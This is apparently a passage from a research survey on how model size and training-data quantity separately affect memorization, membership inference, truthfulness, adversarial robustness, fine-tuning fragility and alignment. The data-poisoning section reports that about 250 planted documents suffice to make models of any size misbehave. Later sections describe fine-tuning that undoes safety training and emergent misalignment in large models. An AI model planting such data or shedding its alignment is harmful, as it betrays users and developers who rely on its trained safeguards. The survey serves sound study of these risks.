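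Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Yet early and late documents differed only weakly in their effect on the finished model. A likely reason is that the learning rate fell steadily to zero, so late documents had smaller initial effects than early ones but less time for those effects to fade. Putting sensitive text first may therefore help less in a stage like this than it did in Hubble.

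### What a single row or diagonal would miss

One of Hubble's two main findings, about model size, comes from models trained on the same 500 billion tokens, so a fixed-token suite could have produced it. The other, that more text weakens memorization, requires comparing corpus sizes, and a fixed-token suite has only one.

Checkpoints from a single run don't measure dilution. If 100 copies of a text are spread evenly through the run, a checkpoint one fifth of the way through has trained on about 20 of them, so the copies make up about the same share of the data as they do at the end. To measure dilution, researchers need the same number of copies in a short run and a long one.

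A constant-ratio suite has the opposite problem. At 100 tokens per parameter, it would compare the 1B model trained on 100 billion tokens with an 8B model trained on 800 billion. If the extra parameters raised the share of correctly completed biographies by 12 percentage points and the extra text lowered it by 12, the suite would show no trend, just as it would if neither model size nor corpus size mattered.

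Randomly varying the number of copies would show how strongly each model responds to repetition, but not whether a weaker response in the 8B model came from its size or from the larger corpus. Hubble can separate these two effects because it has both model sizes at both token budgets.

### Membership inference under two ways of scaling

The same contrast appears in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025). They tested a membership inference method that needs many reference models, some trained with a given text and some without it. The method compares the tested model's loss on the text with the losses in both groups and estimates which group the model resembles more. Most experiments used 128 reference models, and the whole study used more than 4,000, each with 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

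Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results for models trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44M | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
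| 85M | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140M | 7 million | 0.678 |
| 302M | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
| 489M | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604M | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018M | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

Hayes and colleagues found no steady trend with model size when the training set grew in proportion to the model, although they had expected this scaling to keep the results roughly level. But when they trained every size on the same 8.4 million texts, the share of training texts that the method detected, at any given false-alarm rate, rose steadily with size. They repeated this experiment 16 times with different seeds, and the results varied more for the larger models.

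The size trend depends on the design, in the direction that Hubble would predict. Each text appears once in both experiments, but in the first, its share of the training data falls about a hundredfold from the smallest model to the largest, which works against the effect of size. In the second, its share stays the same.

The compute-optimal results are uneven, so they support dilution less strongly than the steady rise supports an effect of size. AUC drops sharply at 489M, recovers at 604M and drops again, which looks more like differences between training runs than a smooth effect of scale. The training schedule alone can change AUC substantially. A finished 140M model had an AUC of 0.678, but another 140M model, measured after the same amount of text but only a tenth of the way through a longer run, had an AUC of 0.573. The researchers attribute the gap to the learning rate.

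In a direct test at one model size, dilution appeared only beyond a certain corpus size. For 140M models trained on between 50,000 and 10 million texts, AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range. More text made membership harder to detect beyond that peak, but a model trained on very little text also revealed less.

Repetition has a clearer effect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44M model for two passes over half its usual texts, AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744, although the total number of training tokens was unchanged. Hubble shows the effect over a much wider range of repetition counts. The next table gives AUC for its 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens, computed with a simpler method based only on the model's loss.

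| Copies | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of inserting a document on its probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, up to 32. Documents inserted once were hard to identify, even with an almost perfect comparison model. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the simplest score identified 3.8% of them, while a refined score with a separate threshold for each type of source identified 31.4%. The detection rate passed 50% somewhere between four and eight copies. These results come from a single model size, so they can't show a trend with scale.

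Their experiment also shows why a rise in a document's probability doesn't prove that the model trained on it. Scientific papers that they never inserted became more probable because the model had trained on similar papers. This gain was larger than the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. They could separate the two gains because they had matched the documents in pairs and flipped a coin to decide which one to insert. After the models went through OLMo 2's full post-training, 89% of the effect of insertion remained.

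Detecting that a text was in the training set is also different from recovering the text. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their method ranked as most likely to be in the training set of a 140M model, 713 of which were. The easiest of those to extract would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A trend in AUC with model size therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of the same trend in word-for-word recall. Many individual membership decisions were also unstable, changing when the researchers retrained the model with a different seed.

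### Count and share in data poisoning

The same question applies to poisoned documents, which someone plants in training data to make a model misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success required a fixed share, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest. In a fixed-token suite, 250 documents would be the same share at every size, so the result would fit either a fixed number or a fixed share. With a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, however, larger models might learn more from each document, and this might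 happen to cancel the dilution. Souly and colleagues also trained their 600-million- and 2-billion-parameter models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the effect was similar, which favours number over share at those two sizes. Hubble did find a dilution effect over a similar range of corpus sizes, but it measured the recall of specific passages, which need not follow the same rule.

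## Do truthfulness, robustness and the effects of fine-tuning follow size or the amount of training?

The best evidence for separating the effects of model size and amount of training is on truthfulness, because one study tested all eight Pythia models at eight points in training. For robustness to attack, researchers have compared model sizes but published little on the amount of pretraining. Several fine-tuning experiments vary the amount of pretraining data at a fixed model size, but most use checkpoints whose learning rates also differ.

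### Truthfulness during Pythia's training

TruthfulQA tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a true statement than to a popular misconception. For a question about what to take for a viral infection, the true answer is to rest and drink fluids, and one false answer is a full course of antibiotics. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who created the test, found that larger models were more likely to choose the misconception. Researchers use the term inverse scaling for cases like this, where models do worse on a task as they scale up.

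Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, which is called inverse scaling. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) examined whether models also get worse at such tasks during training. They tested Pythia models from 70M to 12B parameters after 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 300 billion tokens, using two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and ten tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that show inverse scaling. In one of the ten, Memo Trap, the model must end a famous quotation with a word that differs from the original, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" in "Absence makes the heart grow fonder".

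A regression for each task relates accuracy to the logarithms of parameter count and training tokens and to their interaction. The table gives the t-values, the estimated effects divided by their standard errors. A negative value means that accuracy falls. The last column uses the t-values and the spread of model sizes and checkpoints to compare the effect of ten times the tokens with that of ten times the parameters.

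| Task | Parameters | Tokens | Interaction | Token effect relative to parameter effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | −10.9 | −11.5 | −3.0 | 1.2 |
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | −24.7 | −23.9 | −12.0 | 1.1 |
| Memo Trap | −10.1 | −11.3 | −9.7 | 1.3 |
| Hindsight Neglect (judging bets) | −4.2 | −4.7 | −2.9 | 1.2 |
| Pattern Match Suppression (breaking a repeated pattern) | −3.2 | −9.6 | −6.4 | 3.3 |
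| Resisting Correction (copying text with its mistakes) | +5.1 | +5.6 | −1.9 | 1.2 |

On both versions of TruthfulQA, larger models are less accurate than smaller ones trained on the same number of tokens, and accuracy at a given size falls with more training. The interaction between size and tokens is negative, so larger models lose accuracy faster as they train. Three other tasks follow the same pattern, while four of the remaining prize tasks show no clear pattern across the models. On Resisting Correction, accuracy generally improves with size and training, but the 12B model, which had been among the best, gets worse late in its run.

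Training on ten times as many tokens lowers TruthfulQA scores about as much as using ten times as many parameters. A constant-ratio suite should therefore show a decline with size about twice as steep as Pythia's, and a fixed-compute suite should show almost none. On Pattern Match Suppression, the token effect is about three times as large as the parameter effect. Larger models do worse on this task at equal tokens, but they should do better at equal compute because they train on less text. These estimates apply near the middle of the range, because the two effects interact.

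The t-values overstate the certainty, because the 64 results for each task come from only eight training runs and neighbouring checkpoints are similar. The falling learning rate could also affect the scores. But the rate was still at about 90% of its peak after 64 billion tokens, so it can't easily explain a decline that starts in the first five of the eight checkpoints.

A model with a lower TruthfulQA score hasn't necessarily learned less, since an early checkpoint may avoid a misconception only because it hasn't learned it yet. The TruthfulQA trend concerns falsehoods that people often repeat, and it doesn't extend to false statements in general. Larger OPT models assigned lower probability to the fluent but false text that Xia and colleagues generated.

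### The Inverse Scaling Prize and what followed

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest behind these tasks. It drew 99 submissions, and the organisers awarded 11 third prizes but none of the larger ones. They tested the entries on model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others, trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On most winning tasks, accuracy fell as training compute increased in the majority of families. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the drop wasn't caused by models giving better answers than the ones marked correct.

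The organisers suggest four causes. Some tasks, such as Memo Trap, give an instruction that conflicts with text the model has memorized. Others reward a model for not imitating a bad pattern in its training data, contain an easier task that distracts from the real one, or include worked examples that are correct but misleading. The first two causes could plausibly become stronger with both model size and the amount of training, since either can help a model learn common phrases and errors.

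McKenzie and colleagues call a model "larger" if it used more training compute, whether from more parameters or more data. They warn that comparing families by compute can mislead because the families have different ratios of parameters to data. Based on the Pythia estimates, a fixed-token suite and a constant-ratio suite should have nearly the same slope against compute on TruthfulQA, but the constant-ratio suite's slope should be about twice as steep on Pattern Match Suppression.

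The contest's organisers also tested the effect of more training data at fixed model size, following eight Anthropic models, with 2 million to 52 billion parameters, through training on 400 billion tokens. Michaelov and Bergen compared these results with their own and found them similar over the same range of scales. Beyond that range, the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models began to do worse, as training went on, at three tasks for which Pythia had shown no clear trend.

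*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that accuracy on six of the 11 prize tasks fell with scale and then rose again in still larger models. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend U-shaped or flat on every task. On one prize task that tested resistance to instructions hidden in the input, models instead improved with scale at first and then got worse.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) introduces tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer before answering. Reasoning length is a different kind of scale from parameter count or pretraining data, so this result can't confirm or overturn the Pythia trend.

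Within Pythia's range, the evidence suggests that TruthfulQA scores fall with model size when training tokens are equal, and with training tokens when size is equal. Since more parameters and more text both lower loss, the results also fit the simpler idea that these scores fall as loss falls.

### Robustness with and without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, fine-tuned ten Pythia models as classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or positive film reviews, using 20,000 examples per task for each model. The classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. An automated attack then added a short string of tokens to the input to try to change the model's answer. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong. It excludes initially wrong answers so that a lack of ability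 is not mistaken for a lack of robustness.

Larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter classifier than against the 124-million-parameter one. Size made no visible difference on the task of judging which of two words was longer.

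The results were more regular when the team used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked examples labeled with the right answers. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall because each round used more. Where larger models began more robust, they kept their lead but did not extend it.

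Larger models also better resisted attacks that differed slightly from those in training, but no model size reliably resisted a version that put the added string at the beginning of the input. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained at every size tested, although by less against larger models. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues beyond 12 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

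The robustness analysis uses Pythia's fixed token budget to put attacks on a common scale, and does not treat it as a possible cause of the robustness trend. Every Pythia model is trained on 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute is about 1.8 × 10¹² × N FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters. The compute for a fixed number of attack steps is also proportional to N, so those steps use the same fraction of pretraining compute at every size. In a suite with a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, pretraining compute grows with N², so the same fraction would cover ten times as many attack steps against a model with ten times the parameters. Larger models would then look less robust on this scale even if each step were equally effective at every size.

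Robustness differed less between sizes in Qwen2.5, a newer model family, than in Pythia. The team attributes this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and suspects that its huge pretraining corpus also contributes. The team roughly estimates that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and each of the others on 10.5 trillion, or about 36,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 750 for the largest. More text might make small models more robust and so close the gap with larger ones, but the families also differ in data quality, architecture and post-training.

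The Pythia results support an effect of model size on some tasks when models are trained on the same number of tokens, though each size has only one pretraining run. They provide no estimate of the effect of training on more tokens at a fixed size. The paper lists work on how the choice of pretraining checkpoint affects robustness among its contributions, but its main results don't include any. Public Pythia checkpoints would allow a first test of the effect of training tokens, and the Gemstones checkpoints would allow a cleaner one.

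### Overtraining and fine-tuning

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, report that longer pretraining can leave a model worse off after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, and chose the learning rate that gave each checkpoint the best score on instruction following. Before fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was better than the 2.3-trillion-token one. Afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, roughly level with a checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens. (The original OLMo paper lists 2 trillion tokens for its 1B model, so these checkpoints come from a longer run.)

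The 1B model's decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. OLMo-7B showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 per parameter. If the decline begins at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the 7B model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach it. Alternatively, larger models may be less prone to it. We can't tell from these two models which explanation is right.

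Springer and colleagues acknowledge that the OLMo checkpoints also differ in learning rate. They therefore trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. For the 30-million-parameter model, that is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter.

They first added random noise to the finished models' parameters. For a given amount of noise, perplexity rose more in models that had trained for longer, which they call progressive sensitivity. Longer training also lowers perplexity before noise is added, so perplexity after the noise first fell with more training tokens and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same U-shape. Tuning the learning rate removed the U-shape for some tasks but not others. Perplexity on web text still eventually rose with longer training after fine-tuning on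 maths, code and two of the classification tasks.

Their theory explains the U-shape in a simple two-layer linear network that learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Suppose the network learns a new pattern of strength σ, and noise of size γ then disturbs its parameters. If d is the network's width, the resulting change in loss is at least

σ × (2dγ² − σ).

Learning the pattern lowers the loss but also creates a new direction in which noise can do damage. For a strong pattern, the gain is larger than the damage, but once σ drops below 2dγ², the damage is larger and further training makes the disturbed network worse. Real language models are far more complicated, so this shows how overtraining could happen but doesn't establish that it happens this way in OLMo.

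### Learning rate as a rival explanation

The main reply, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), attributes the effect mostly to the falling learning rate in pretraining. The explanation depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move a little. In simple networks trained at a constant learning rate η, sharpness grows until it reaches about 2/η, so halving the learning rate doubles that limit. A sharper model changes more with each fine-tuning step and forgets more of what it learned before.

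They measured sharpness by adding random noise and recording how much the model's predictions changed, a method very close to Springer and colleagues' noise test. The two teams agree that late checkpoints are more sensitive but disagree about the cause. The best evidence that the learning rate is the cause comes from SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose learning rate was constant for most of pretraining. In both models, sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then climbed steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues had already found that damage from quantization also increased when the learning rate began to fall.

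The learning rate explains the OLMo-1B result well, but it doesn't fully account for the small models trained from scratch. Those models all ended training with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained longer were still more fragile. Rofin and colleagues' account could explain this if sharpness also depends on how many steps a model spends at low learning rates, since a longer run has more of them. A direct test would be to train models on different numbers of tokens but with the same final cooldown. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

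The damage from fine-tuning depends on how it is done as well as on the length of pretraining. In four 1B models, including OLMo and Hubble, fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more general ability at the same training loss. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeats the OLMo-1B experiment with a gradual change from pretraining text to instruction data. This reduced the harm from overtraining, as did mixing in some pretraining text throughout fine-tuning.

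*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) gives some independent support to the original finding. It reports that longer pretraining can make OLMo less stable when researchers fine-tune it on school maths problems. Stability here means that the final models are similar despite small disturbances during fine-tuning, not that they score well on tests. The checkpoints have the same learning-rate problem as before.

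There is therefore good evidence that the amount of training data has an effect at equal size below 100 million parameters, where the runs were completed. At 1 billion parameters, the effects of longer training have not been separated from those of a lower learning rate. The difference between OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B may reflect an effect of size at equal tokens, but the comparison includes only two models, and the decline may start later in the larger one.

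### Resistance to alignment

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developers want, such as by refusing harmful requests. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how easily further fine-tuning undoes this training. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more of the desired examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster, which the researchers call rebound.

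Ji and colleagues' explanation treats a language model as a program for compressing text, with limited capacity to share between datasets. When training on new data changes the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining corpus is a million times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data should change about a million times as much as the fit to the corpus. They compare this to two springs in series, where the softer one stretches further under the same force. The derivation assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they list as its main theoretical limitation.

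Ji and colleagues varied size with three Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and data with TinyLlama checkpoints from 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. In both comparisons, the larger or longer-trained models lost the desired behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. The compression theory directly predicts the effect of data, but much less can be inferred from it about size, and they leave the quantitative relationship to future work.

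Neither comparison fully isolates its variable. Qwen isn't a controlled suite with a documented token budget for each size, so the larger models may differ in training data as well as size. The TinyLlama checkpoints are all the same size, but they cover only a 1.5-fold increase in tokens and come from different points in one run. If the learning rate was falling over that period, Rofin and colleagues' explanation could apply too.

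Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also find that later fine-tuning reverses alignment, but they propose a different mechanism, in which the reversal is stronger when the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible answers. One measure of concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 if a single token gets all the probability and 0.1 if ten tokens share it equally. Fine-tuning data with little variety make the distribution narrower. In their controlled experiments, less varied data led to a stronger reversal, as the theory predicted.

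This suggests another reading of the Qwen result. A larger model may rebound faster, whatever its pretraining budget, because it fits the same few thousand alignment examples more closely and ends up with a narrower distribution. Huang and colleagues also found that a model relearns the desired behaviour faster the second time, so some effect of the first round of alignment remains even after the behaviour has weakened. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts the elastic account and extends it from whole datasets to individual training examples.

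The evidence suggests that rebound increases with both model size and the amount of training data, but it does not firmly establish either effect with the other held constant. Fine-tuning the models in Hubble's grid would test both effects at once.

### From base models to assistants

Most of the Pythia results describe base models, and post-training can add a behaviour that a base model lacks. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on text cut into tokens in an unusual way. The post-trained models could continue such text coherently but the base models couldn't, and much of the improvement came from the first step of post-training, which trains the model on example answers. A robustness trend measured only on base models would not have shown this improvement.

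Safety training also seems to change the trend with size. In Howe and colleagues' tests of post-trained Qwen2.5 assistants, each larger model refused harmful requests under attack more reliably than the last. The researchers think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example, as they did in adversarial training. If so, the adversarial training results are a better guide to assistants than the uneven results for classifiers without that training. But the Qwen models' post-training may also have differed between sizes.

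Some effects may appear only far above 12 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Severity correlated with size (r = 0.67), but the models came from different families, so size wasn't the only difference. "Overtrained" in the title refers to fine-tuning for too many steps, not to too much pretraining. Stopping fine-tuning earlier avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of performance on the intended task.

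The overtraining results are the least certain to generalize. Springer and colleagues tested fine-tuning on examples but left reinforcement learning, now a large part of how companies train assistants, to later work. OLMo-1B was also trained with a ratio of tokens to parameters that few large models approach. The finding is most relevant to small models that developers train for a very long time and then adapt, such as those for phones or laptops.
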